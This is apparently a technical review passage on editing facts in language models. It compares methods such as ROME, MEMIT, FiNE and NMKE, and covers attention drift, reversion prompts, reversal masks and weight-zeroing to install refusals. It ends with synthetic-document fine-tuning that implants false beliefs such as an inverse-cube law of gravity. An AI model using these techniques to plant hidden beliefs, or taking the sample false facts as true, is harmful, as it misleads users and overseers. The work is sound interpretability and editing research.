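A single ROME edit cut GPT-J's pass rate from 79.7% to 11.9% on relation tests and from 62.0% to 30.4% on distracting-neighbour tests. On ordinary neighbour prompts, which leave out the edited subject, the score fell only from 82.4% to 80.3%. On the relation tests, the edited model gave the new answer an average probability of 48.4%, even though that answer was unrelated to the questions, and gave the true answer 3.3%.

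Attention may not be the reason, because ROME changes the vector at the subject's last token whatever the question is, and the new vector might make "New York" more likely in every context. To trace the damage, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model on the distracting-neighbour prompts and stored the outputs of its attention and MLP layers. They then ran the unedited model on the same prompts, replacing the outputs of six adjacent layers at one token with the stored ones. If the unedited model does worse with this change, those outputs contribute to the damage.

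The edit lowered the probability of the true answer by 5.26 percentage points. MLP outputs from around the edited layer reproduced up to 4.59 points of this drop, and attention outputs at the last token in the middle and upper layers reproduced up to 3.74. These effects add up to more than the total because they are successive steps on the same path. The edited MLP changes the subject's vector, and attention carries that change to the end of the prompt. This experiment doesn't show that the attention weights changed, because an attention layer's output also changes when its heads copy a different vector with the same attention weights.

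The researchers measured the attention weights separately, comparing the last token's weights before and after the edit for each head in the layers that mattered. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The total divergence correlated with the probability of the edit's answer at 0.62 on the relation test and 0.49 on the distracting-neighbour test, so in a linear model it would account for 38% and 24% of the variation.

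The distance that the edit moved the subject's vector was a much weaker predictor of the wrong answer than the drift was, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.01. This is evidence against the possibility that a large edit causes both the drift and the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main trigger is excessive attention to the subject by a few heads, but the correlations support this only in part. The largest shift in any one head towards the subject's last token correlated with the wrong answer at 0.55 on the distracting-neighbour test, which is higher than the correlation for the total drift, and at 0.53 on the relation test, which is lower.

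### Restoring the attention weights

A more direct test is to undo the drift. Wang and colleagues ran the unedited model on each prompt, saved its attention weights and made the edited model use them in ten consecutive layers. The edited MLP stayed in place, so the heads still copied vectors that the edit had changed.

With the old weights in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the true answer rose by 28.6% on one test and 739.2% on the other, while the probability of the edit's answer fell by 54.0% and 89.6%. These are relative changes, and the larger ones appear to come from the relation test, where the true answer had so little probability left that even a modest recovery is a large percentage increase. Restoring only one score in each head, the one between the last token and the subject's last token, worked nearly as well as restoring all the weights.

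The changed weights, and not only the changed vector, cause much of the spread to other questions. It would also help to know how restoring the weights affects the edited fact. If the model also stops answering "New York" when asked where the tower is, restoring the weights has simply switched the edit off.

### A penalty on drifting heads

A method can also discourage drift while it is choosing the edit. Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to ROME's search for the new value. Let $\alpha_j^{l,h}$ be the last token's attention weights in head $h$ of layer $l$ when the edit prompt follows random opening $j$, and let $\alpha_j^{l,h}(z)$ be the same weights after the search inserts a trial vector $z$. The penalty is

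$$R(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\;\sum_{(l,h)\in H_j} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\alpha_j^{l,h}\,\|\,\alpha_j^{l,h}(z)\right)$$

$N$ is the number of openings, and $H_j$ is the set of heads that, after the edit, attend more to the subject's last token than any head in the same layer did before it. The search minimises ROME's usual objective plus $\gamma$ times this penalty, with $\gamma = 0.01$ for GPT-J.

Take the head from the theory section whose attention to the subject rose from 27% to 73%, with the remainder on one other token. If some other head in its layer already gave the subject 80% before the edit, there is no penalty. If the previous maximum was 50%, the penalty for this head is

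$$0.27\,\ln\frac{0.27}{0.73}+0.73\,\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx 0.46$$

The table gives the percentage of tests that GPT-J passed.

| | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Relation | Distracting neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 20.9 | 17.7 | 82.4 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.6 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.4 | 80.9 | 27.8 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 99.6 | 95.5 | 81.4 | 25.8 | 38.0 |
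| MEMIT with SADR | 99.5 | 93.2 | 81.4 | 34.7 | 47.4 |

With ROME, SADR recovered 60% of the loss on the distracting-neighbour test but only 23% of the loss on the relation test. The pattern was similar in Llama-3-8B, where the relation score rose from 29.4% to 47.7%, far below the unedited model's 92.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit may also erase or obscure other information the model stores about the subject, which adjusting attention would not restore.

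SADR lowered the generalisation score by only about three points, but the pass criterion is lenient, and the new answer's average probability on paraphrases fell from 76.9% to 53.7%. SADR does more than weaken the edit, because when the researchers weakened or strengthened ROME by varying the number of search steps, the learning rate or its existing penalty, they got a worse trade-off between success and specificity. Penalising every head also worked less well than penalising only those that attend too much, so some drift is probably harmless or even useful.

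SADR changes how the method chooses the edit, but the result is still a fixed change to an MLP. So at least part of the drift comes from how ROME searches for its value, not from applying one change to all inputs.

### Prompts that bring back the old answer

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite failure. They call an edit superficial if the model passes the usual tests but returns to the old answer when the prompt opens with certain text. For an edit that replaces Joe Biden with Donald Trump as president of the United States, these openings include a Wikipedia summary about Biden, his name repeated several times, and the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The table shows the percentage of cases in which edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer.

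| | Wikipedia summary | Repeated name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These figures do not show how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND (which uses a trained network to predict the weight changes). They did not use AlphaEdit to select prompts, yet it still failed more often than ROME after two of the three openings, so the weakness isn't specific to the methods used to find the prompts.

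To find where the old answer comes from, they ran the edited model with and without the opening, then copied the residual stream at one token and layer from the run with the opening into the other run. Copying at the subject's last token in early layers made the new answer less likely, but the old one didn't overtake it. Copying at the prompt's last token had its main effect in late layers, where the old answer did overtake the new one. This second result is less informative than it looks, because by the late layers the residual stream at that position contains nearly everything that determines the next word, so copying it is bound to reproduce the other run's answer.

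Xie and colleagues then looked for the layers that put the old answer there. They used the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's final output matrix, as if no layers remained, to show which tokens that vector favours. At the last token, MLP layers lowered the old answer's probability, while certain late attention layers raised it sharply. When the researchers set those attention layers' output to zero and repeated the swap, the old answer no longer overtook the new one.

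The logit lens showed the new answer building up more slowly at the subject when the opening was present, mainly in layers 5 to 15. The old answer still ranked below the new one in these layers. The slower buildup is consistent with a drop in the edit's strength $s$, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not measure $s$ itself. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, where vectors are still far from their final form.

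They then removed the individual heads whose output gave the old answer a probability above 0.1 under the logit lens. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, zeroing these heads lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. Across three models and two editing methods, the old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points and the new answer's rose by 3 to 14. These heads therefore contribute to the reversion, but the old answer remained more probable on average in all six cases. Something else must account for the rest, perhaps other heads or the weakened edit.

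A head's output matrix can be broken down further by singular value decomposition, which writes the output as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$W_O\,x=\sum_i \lambda_i(x)\,u_i$$

The directions $u_i$ are the same for every prompt, while the coefficients $\lambda_i$ depend on the head's input. For each head, Xie and colleagues picked the directions that most promoted the old answer. In one head in the last layer of Llama 3, the top tenth of the directions put the old answer among the five highest-ranked tokens in 72% of cases, compared with 3% for the new answer. Removing such directions lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6%. Part of this result is guaranteed, because Xie and colleagues chose the directions for promoting the old answer.

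More importantly, none of this shows that the heads retrieve stored knowledge. Every opening names or describes the old answer, and Park and colleagues found that unedited models also tend to copy an answer just mentioned in the prompt. A head that copies "Biden" from the opening and a head that extracts it from the vector at "United States" would look the same under the logit lens. Recording which positions the heads attend to would help distinguish them, as would testing an unedited model on the same openings with false answers.

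Another experiment partly avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget facts about chosen subjects, then used an automated search to find a string of tokens, not necessarily mentioning the answer, that made it answer again. Removing the top tenth of the directions in the relevant heads lowered the probability of the forgotten answer from 54.0% to 29.0%. This suggests that late heads can bring out knowledge the model still has, but the experiment used 50 prompts, and the forgetting came from ordinary training, not a locate-then-edit method.

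### One mask for many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that ROME and MEMIT write such a strong signal at the edited layer that later layers attend to it disproportionately, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it. They call this overattention and think it is how edits succeed, not a side effect.

Their main evidence is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the edited matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask, entry by entry, sets some of the weights to zero. The researchers trained one mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits by minimising

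$$\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}+\max(0,\;p-0.1)+\max\!\left(0,\;3-\log\frac{P(\text{old})}{P(\text{new})}\right)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the masked model's predictions depart from those of the original model, $\beta$ sets the weight of that term, and $p$ is the share of weights set to zero. The second term discourages masks that remove more than 10% of the weights. The last one disappears once the old answer is about 20 times as likely as the new one.

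They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on, counting an edit as reversed if the old answer became more likely than the new one. For MEMIT, they masked only one of the edited layers. They used GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 7 billion. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| | Weights set to zero in the masked layer | Unseen edits reversed | Same top answer as unedited model | Perplexity: unedited / edited / masked |
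|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8 / 44.5 / 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5 / 9.6 / 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4 / 8.1 / 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8 / 17.9 / 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5 / 10.8 / 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4 / 7.7 / 7.7 |

Without a mask, the old answer was more likely in at most 7.2% of cases. The ROME mask also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2 on ten relations absent from the mask's training data, so it can't have worked only by learning the most common answers for each relation. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, ROME's success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits depend on the masked weights and cannot easily bypass them.

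The mask removes a weight's original value along with ROME's change to it. If ROME raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, undoing the edit would subtract 0.02, but the mask subtracts 0.52. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers' measure of the size of ROME's change was about a tenth as large at the masked positions as over the whole matrix (1.85 versus 18.47), and only 18% of the masked weights were among those ROME had changed most. Most of what the mask removes was therefore probably there before the edit.

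They also compared the trained mask with simpler ways of choosing weights. When they chose the largest weights in the edited matrix, setting them to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their original values. The trained mask may likewise be a second edit that counteracts the first. In GPT-2 XL, that edit would be large, since 10% of the matrix is about a million weights.

One mask may also work for many facts because of how ROME computes its edits, whatever later heads do with the result. Every ROME edit to a given layer uses the same matrix $C$, and a subject's key probably has something in common with the keys of other subjects, so the updates could share a structure. The drop to 38% doesn't identify a mechanism either, because the mask's training made old answers more likely than new ones, which should hinder new edits by any mechanism. Comparing the mask with a random one that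 removes the same number of weights would show how much of the drop is just damage to the layer.

### Attention weights and attention contributions

To link the mask to attention, Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each attention and MLP layer added to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55 and also sharply raised the contributions of later attention layers. In Llama-3.2, the main increase came much later, in attention layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these increases in attention contributions, while the later MLPs mostly behaved as they had before the edit. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) also attributes most of the shift towards the new answer to middle and late attention layers.

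These are attention contributions, not attention weights. A head's contribution from one position is its attention weight there multiplied by the effect of the vector it copies. Suppose that before an edit, a head gives the subject a weight of 0.3, and the vector there adds 1 point to the new answer's score per unit of attention. If the weight is 0.6 after the edit and the vector adds 5 points per unit, the head's contribution from the subject has risen from 0.3 points to 3.

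| | Attention weight | Points per unit of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Only the weight changes | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Only the vector changes | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Both change | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 |

The contribution would rise fivefold even if the head's attention weights stayed the same. We should therefore expect any edit that writes a strong vector at the subject to raise attention contributions sharply, because the vector can reach the last token only through attention. This rise isn't evidence that the edit has captured attention.

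The example also shows that the share of an effect due to attention weights depends on which model we start from. The contribution rises by 2.7 points in total. Changing only the weight in the original model adds 0.3 points, or 11% of the rise. Restoring the old weight in the edited model lowers the contribution from 3.0 to 1.5, which removes 56% of the rise. Wang and colleagues ran the second kind of experiment. It shows that restoring the weights would prevent many errors, but the same weights might have done little harm without the edited vector.

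An edit might need larger attention weights to avoid being diluted. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which tried installing new behaviour directly in attention heads, reports that a new value on its own is diluted because the head averages it with values from other positions. The installation worked better when it also changed where the head attended. A head similarly dilutes the effect of an edited MLP when it divides its attention among many tokens.

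The best test of whether edits need heads to attend more to the subject is in an appendix by Wang and colleagues. ROME's search improves the new value in small steps that follow the gradient, the direction that raises the new answer's probability fastest. For 100 facts in GPT-2 XL, the researchers removed the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights. The search could still improve what the heads copied, but any increase in their attention to the subject would be incidental. The results were polarised. For about half of the facts, which they called easy to edit, the new answer still reached a probability above 95%. They called the rest hard to edit. The table shows the percentage of tests passed, with specificity measured by the distracting-neighbour test.

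| | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy facts, no edit | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| Easy facts, ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| Easy facts, attention gradient removed | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard facts, no edit | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| Hard facts, ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| Hard facts, attention gradient removed | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

For the easy facts, removing the gradient more than doubled the specificity score without reducing efficacy, so ROME had drawn more attention to the subject than necessary. For the hard facts, removing it lowered efficacy from 98.4% to 71.4%, so the search had relied more on attention there. Across all the facts, the more attention drifted under ordinary ROME, the harder the fact tended to be to edit without the gradient (correlation 0.75).

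The test is limited because the researchers sorted the facts by the outcome, which made some difference in efficacy between the groups inevitable. The heads could also respond to the new vector, so attention weights could still have risen as a by-product. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that all edits succeed by capturing attention. SADR provides further evidence against that claim, since it penalised the heads that attended most to the subject and left ROME's efficacy at 99.8%. Extra attention seems to be an easy way for ROME's search to make an edit succeed when nothing penalises it, and some facts seem to need it more than others.

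The idea of an overwhelming signal also fits GPT-2 XL much better than Llama-3.2. Holmov and colleagues report that ROME's new answers had an average probability of 87% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 4.5% for the original answers before editing. In Llama-3.2, the new answers averaged only 0.02%. That is about eight times the figure for the original answers but hardly overwhelming, unless the measurement missed the tokens that actually began the model's answers.

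### Whether the old fact is erased or suppressed

Holmov and colleagues may be right that the old fact survives even if they are wrong about the mechanism. For ROME, the theory alone makes survival likely, because the edit replaces the old value in one layer and leaves the other layers unchanged. The fact could therefore count as erased from the edited layer but not from the whole model.

The mask is only moderate evidence for survival, because changing a million weights could create a preference for the old answer rather than uncover an existing one. The mask's success with unseen facts makes that less likely, since it would have to produce the right answer for subjects outside its training data. But the masked models gave the same top answer as the unedited model in only 60% to 78% of cases. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) sets a stricter standard,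 under which reversing an edit includes restoring the original model's behaviour.

Recovering the old fact without changing the weights is stronger evidence that the edited model still holds it. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) introduces MEMENTO, a method that learns a signal and adds it to the prompt to steer an edited model back towards its original answers. Across three models and five editing methods, it recovered the original answers for 80% of edited facts that were not in its training data. A general signal could hardly contain the answers to questions it was not trained on, so the edited models must still have held most of them.

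Holmov and colleagues argue that suppression also explains why edits fail to change related facts. Suppression may contribute, but even an edit that completely erased the original fact would not change related facts that the model stores separately.

The old fact's survival in other layers also does not show that attention is responsible for the suppression. The fact would remain there even if every head attended exactly as before, and the new answer would win by adding more to the score. Survival does explain why the old answer always has some lead for the edit to overcome, and why a prompt that strengthens the old answer can bring it back. An edit that changed more of the layers holding the fact should then revert less often. The results from Xie and colleagues are mixed. After a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, MEMIT, which edits several layers, reverted less often than ROME in Qwen2.5-7B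 (35% versus 56%) but more often in Qwen2.5-14B (74% versus 60%).

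## Trials of narrower and broader weight edits

An edit may fail because the weights are fixed, because the method changed the wrong part of the model, or because the change is too local or fitted to too little text. Trials that vary an edit's location, size or training text can help separate these explanations. For example, if a broad change to the weights works in contexts where a local change fails, fixed weights can't be the main obstacle, because both changes are fixed.

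### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

ROME and MEMIT edit early and middle MLP layers because causal tracing, averaged over many facts, identified those layers as important. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing also predicts where an edit to an individual fact will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they added noise to lower the right answer's probability. Then, for each layer, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers and measured the share of the lost probability that returned. If noise lowers the probability from 0.92 to almost zero and restoring the layers raises it to 0.37, that share is 40%. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

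For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but this made little difference to whether the edits succeeded. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

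This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they repeated the analysis with four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and with three other editing methods. In these trials the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the editing task used the same noised subject as tracing. Editing five layers instead of one, to match the five restored layers, didn't help.

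They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit to one layer can override what the model has gathered in others. Causal tracing would then show where an unedited model carries a fact, but not where an editor should intervene. ROME's success is therefore not evidence that facts are stored in the layers it edits, and when ROME fails, we can't assume that it missed the layer where the fact was stored.

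Where a fact is stored might still matter when the prompt strengthens the old answer. Tracing was no better at predicting success on paraphrases, and many CounterFact paraphrases begin with unrelated text. One prompt about the Autonomous University of Madrid starts with the end of a sentence about Sallie Beavers Riley. However, Park and colleagues found that unrelated openings do much less harm than openings that mention the old answer, so these paraphrases are only a mild test.

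*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that the traced layer isn't essential. Removing the localisation step from ROME in LLaMA-3-8B reduced its success rate only from 99.4% to 96.1%. The share of the subject's other properties that stayed the same rose from 41.9% to 55.7%, but the model's text became more repetitive.

### Editing about twenty neurons

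Pan and colleagues think that causal tracing is too coarse and focuses too much on the subject. Their method, FiNE, edits single neurons instead of a whole layer. It scores each neuron by how much it adds to the old answer at the last token of the prompt:

$$\text{score}_n = c_n(x)\,(w_t \cdot v_n)$$

As before, $c_n(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $v_n$ is its output vector, while $w_t$ is the row of the model's final matrix that gives the score of token $t$ in the old answer. If a neuron's activation is 3 and its output vector adds 0.4 to the score of "Paris" per unit of activation, the neuron scores 1.2. For each token of the old answer, FiNE picks the five highest-scoring neurons outside the last three layers. It then trains an update to each of these neurons' output vectors to make the new answer likely.

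The method edits about 20 neurons per fact. In LLaMA-2-7B, this changes fewer than 100,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME. The table shows results for LLaMA-3-8B as percentages.

| | Edit success | Success with other names for the subject | Subject's other properties unchanged | Logical consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.1 | 23.1 | – | 21.7 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 | 21.2 |
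| MEMIT | 99.1 | 72.6 | 39.5 | 20.7 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 79.5 | 17.5 | 23.2 |
| FiNE with random neurons | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 22.4 |

This is the best case for neuron editing. FiNE more than doubled ROME's specificity, and its edits also carried over better to other names for the subject. In one example, the researchers changed the occupation of the actress Jean Smart to cello teacher. LLaMA-2 still gave her birthplace as Seattle after FiNE's edit, but changed it to the Czech Republic after ROME's. The unedited model's 23% suggests the scoring gives credit for partly correct answers, so the absolute figures are probably too high, but this should affect all the methods.

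Editing neurons chosen at random gave 42 of the 49 points of specificity that FiNE gained over ROME. Most of that gain therefore comes from changing few neurons or from how FiNE trains the change, not from finding the neurons that hold the fact. The choice of neurons mattered more when the subject was called by another name, raising success from 79.0% to 89.6%, and from 60.8% to 90.6% in GPT-J.

Pan and colleagues also restricted FiNE to layer 5 of LLaMA-2, the layer ROME edits. FiNE left 80.2% of the subject's other properties unchanged, compared with 49.1% for ROME, and the two methods did about equally well on other names (73.7% and 72.2%). So the choice of layer doesn't fully explain ROME's poor specificity.

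FiNE's choice of the last token may also help. ROME's edit responds to the subject's key, which is the same whether the question is about Jean Smart's job or her birthplace. At the last token, attention has already combined the subject with the question, so a neuron there can be active for one question and inactive for the other. Attention makes a fixed edit more precise in this respect, but it may also make the edit more fragile, because text before the subject can change the vector at the last token. Pan and colleagues varied the subject's name and the question but didn't add text before the prompt, so their results don't show how well FiNE's edits hold up when the context mentions the old answer.

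Every method in the table scored within two points of the unedited model on logical consequences. FiNE's small edits were also easier to combine. ROME already performed poorly with 100 edits in GPT-J, and it stopped working with more. FiNE lost some accuracy but still worked with 800, and it roughly matched MEMIT on four of the measures. Pan and colleagues did not compare FiNE with AlphaEdit.

### Thousands of edits in a row

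Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, did make that comparison for their own method, NMKE. It takes AlphaEdit's weight update and applies it only to selected neurons. To score a neuron, it adds the neuron's contribution $s_n$ to the MLP's input vector $x$ again, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, and measures how much more likely the answer $y$ becomes:

$$\log p(y \mid x + \lambda s_n) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

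Like the logit lens, this method skips the later layers. NMKE keeps both "knowledge-general" neurons, which raise the answer's probability on many prompts, and "knowledge-specific" neurons, which score very high on at least one prompt. It keeps more neurons when the scores are spread evenly over the layer and fewer when a few neurons score much higher than the rest.

The researchers tested the distinction in LLaMA-2-7B by switching off neurons while the model answered multiple-choice college biology questions. Switching off ten general neurons reduced accuracy from 37.5% to 4.2%, and the model often produced brackets or corrupted symbols instead of an answer. Switching off ten neurons specific to college biology lowered it by only about 2 percentage points. An edit that disturbs the general neurons could therefore badly impair the model, although NMKE deliberately edits some of them.

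NMKE makes much broader edits than FiNE. In Llama-3-8B, it selected about 6,100 to 7,300 (42% to 51%) of the 14,336 neurons in each of five layers. The table gives the results of editing CounterFact facts one after another in this model. Each cell shows the percentages for efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

| | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 23 / 13 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
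| MEMIT | 8 / 3 / 6 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 99 / 80 / 71 | 99 / 76 / 32 | 22 / 13 / 4 |
| NMKE | 97 / 56 / 80 | 99 / 65 / 50 | 98 / 67 / 38 |

NMKE kept working long after the other methods had failed. After 5,000 edits to Llama 3 from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, NMKE succeeded on 86% of edits and AlphaEdit on 2%. The model scored 53% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with NMKE and 27% with AlphaEdit. The gap in edit success was much smaller in two other models after 2,000 ZsRE edits. AlphaEdit succeeded on 89% and NMKE on 90% in GPT-2 XL, and the figures were 92% and 96% in Qwen2.5-7B. AlphaEdit's collapse therefore seems partly specific to Llama 3, though the results have no error bars.

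With fewer edits, NMKE's narrower changes carried over less well to new wordings than AlphaEdit's. After 100 CounterFact edits, NMKE succeeded on 56% of paraphrases and AlphaEdit on 80%. On ZsRE, both scored 95%. The difference may be due to the unrelated text at the start of many CounterFact paraphrases. If Liu and colleagues kept that text, this is the closest either neuron method has come to being tested in a changed context. They didn't test openings related to the fact.

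NMKE's success over thousands of edits is probably better evidence about damage to the weights than about attention. In layer 8, after 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit had moved the weights about twice as far from their original values as NMKE (average distances of 1.29 and 0.60). When Liu and colleagues scaled each neuron's update by its importance instead of leaving some neurons unchanged, success after 2,000 ZsRE edits fell from 94% to 72% and specificity from 74% to 19%. Leaving some neurons unchanged therefore matters, but a random mask of the same size might also protect the model. Random neurons did well in FiNE's trials, so testing such a mask would be a useful control.

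### Features instead of neurons

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proposes editing learned features instead of neurons, to avoid disturbing neurons that serve several subjects at once. A feature is a pattern over many neurons, and ideally it is active for only one kind of content. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vector from a small number of active features. There are several times as many features in total as the neurons or dimensions they replace.

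In two of Google's Gemma-2 models, removing the single most active feature after the MLP lowered the right answer's probability by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of removing the top neuron. Features were also more selective than neurons. The researchers chose features for facts from five relations, then varied the share of the 2,591 input facts that belonged to those relations. The features were nearly inactive when the share was zero and became steadily more active as it grew. The corresponding neurons were active even at zero.

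A feature has no weights of its own in the language model, so an editor has to work out which of the model's weights correspond to it. The team's method, FeatureEdit, uses the autoencoder to find which neurons the feature's pattern involves, then sets the matching weights in the MLP's output matrix to zero where the pattern exceeds a threshold. To test it, the team trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a social security number, with six questions about each, and then tried to erase the facts.

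| | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Fact erased, original question | about 65% | about 80% |
| Fact erased, reworded question | about 25% | about 70% |
| Unrelated questions still answered correctly | about 20% | about 70% |
| Relative change in perplexity | about 0.3 | about 0.1 |

Both edits are fixed changes to MLP weights, so being fixed can't explain why their results differ on reworded questions. The difference suggests that neuron edits often fail on paraphrases because they target poorly chosen places. The evidence is limited, though, because the comparison tested erasing answers, which is easier than installing them, used facts from recent training instead of the model's original training, and didn't include ROME or AlphaEdit. Chen and colleagues also consider their way of translating features into weights suboptimal.

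### Installing refusals by switching off weights

Editing facts may be a special case, since the edit has to make one particular answer more likely than another. Fixed edits can also change a general behaviour. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, made four instruction-tuned models refuse harmful requests by setting selected rows of their weight matrices to zero. A row contains the weights that produce one number in a matrix's output. Zeroing a row of an MLP's input matrix switches off a neuron, while zeroing a row of its output matrix removes one coordinate of what the layer adds to the residual stream. They also allowed edits to rows in the attention matrices, not just the MLPs.

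To choose the rows, they measured how strongly a model tended to start a refusal at the end of a prompt, and compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones. This cancels out what the two requests share, such as topic words and grammar. They then used attribution methods to estimate how much each row contributed to the difference. They did not train the model further or monitor its inputs afterwards.

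The edited models refused nearly all requests involving hate or crime, two of the five kinds of harm in the tests, while rarely refusing harmless ones. To check for side effects, the researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and performance on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They also tested the models on SorryBench, which contains unsafe requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains safe requests that look unsafe. They had used neither set to choose the rows. They report that the refusals carried over to unfamiliar prompts, so a fixed edit can work on many inputs that share no subject or wording.

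The choice of rows mattered, since refusals stayed close to their original level when the researchers zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. But two attribution methods chose largely different rows, and both sets installed refusal. Hase and colleagues found something similar for facts. An edit can work in many places, so a successful edit does not identify the one place where a behaviour is stored.

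The study also shows that a method can consistently select the same neurons without selecting the right ones. Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B by average activation, once using 8 sample texts and once using 128. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.994), but removing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows raised perplexity to about 140,000. With integrated gradients, the kind of attribution used to find knowledge neurons, the rankings were slightly less stable (0.965), but perplexity after the same removal was only 98. Agreement between searches is therefore weak evidence that they have found the neurons that matter, and the consistency scores in ablation studies call for similar caution.

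Refusal is probably easier to install than a false fact. An instruction-tuned model can already refuse, so the edit only has to make refusal more likely, and it doesn't have to overcome contrary knowledge spread across the model.

### Training on synthetic documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested a much broader change. It measured belief depth, which is how deeply a model takes up a false fact. A deep belief should affect related tasks and reasoning, withstand scrutiny and challenge, and have internal representations similar to those of true statements. These standards are stricter than CounterFact's tests of efficacy and generalisation.

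They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. A third group contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The last group concerned events after the model's training data ended. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and then tried three ways of implanting it:

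| Method | What the researchers did | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tried 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best | Only the context |
| AlphaEdit | Split the description into single-sentence claims and edited each one | MLP weights in a few layers |
| Synthetic-document fine-tuning | Trained on 40,000 generated documents that assume the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages | Small matrices added with LoRA |

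The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers. After training, the added matrices are the same for every input, so this edit is fixed in the same sense as AlphaEdit's.

To measure how far a fact spread, the researchers gave the models tasks that never stated it. A model that has absorbed the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also give different safety advice to a commercial bakery and a different estimate of the bakery's oven maintenance costs. The researchers used another model to classify each response as consistent with the false fact or the true one. Prompting and synthetic documents passed these tests for most facts, while AlphaEdit often installed one aspect of a fact without the rest.

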